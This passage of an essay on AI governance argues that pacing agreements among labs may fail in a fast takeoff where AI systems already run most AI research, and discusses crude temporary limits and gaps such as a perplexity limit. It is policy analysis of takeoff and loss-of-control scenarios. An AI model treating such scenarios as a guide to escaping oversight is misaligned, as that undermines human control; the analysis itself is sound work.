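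So pacing could fail in a fast takeoff, along with the routes it is supposed to protect. If the first convincing warning comes after AI systems have taken over most AI research, companies and governments will be negotiating about systems that change every few weeks. In that case, pacing has the same precondition as the routes, so it isn't an independent backup.

The first agreement to slow takeoff doesn't have to be a good one. A few leading laboratories could adopt a crude, temporary limit within weeks, without a treaty or a law, and use the months they gained to negotiate a better one. Larsen and colleagues hope for something similar, a baseline standard that people keep amending. This approach is most likely to work if laboratories start while a few months still matter, in response to warnings from systems too weak to do irreversible harm, such as the incidents of 2026. A small group that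 discovered Byrnes's new approach to AI might give no such warning and might never have signed the agreement. A perplexity limit also wouldn't apply to its systems if they didn't learn by predicting text.
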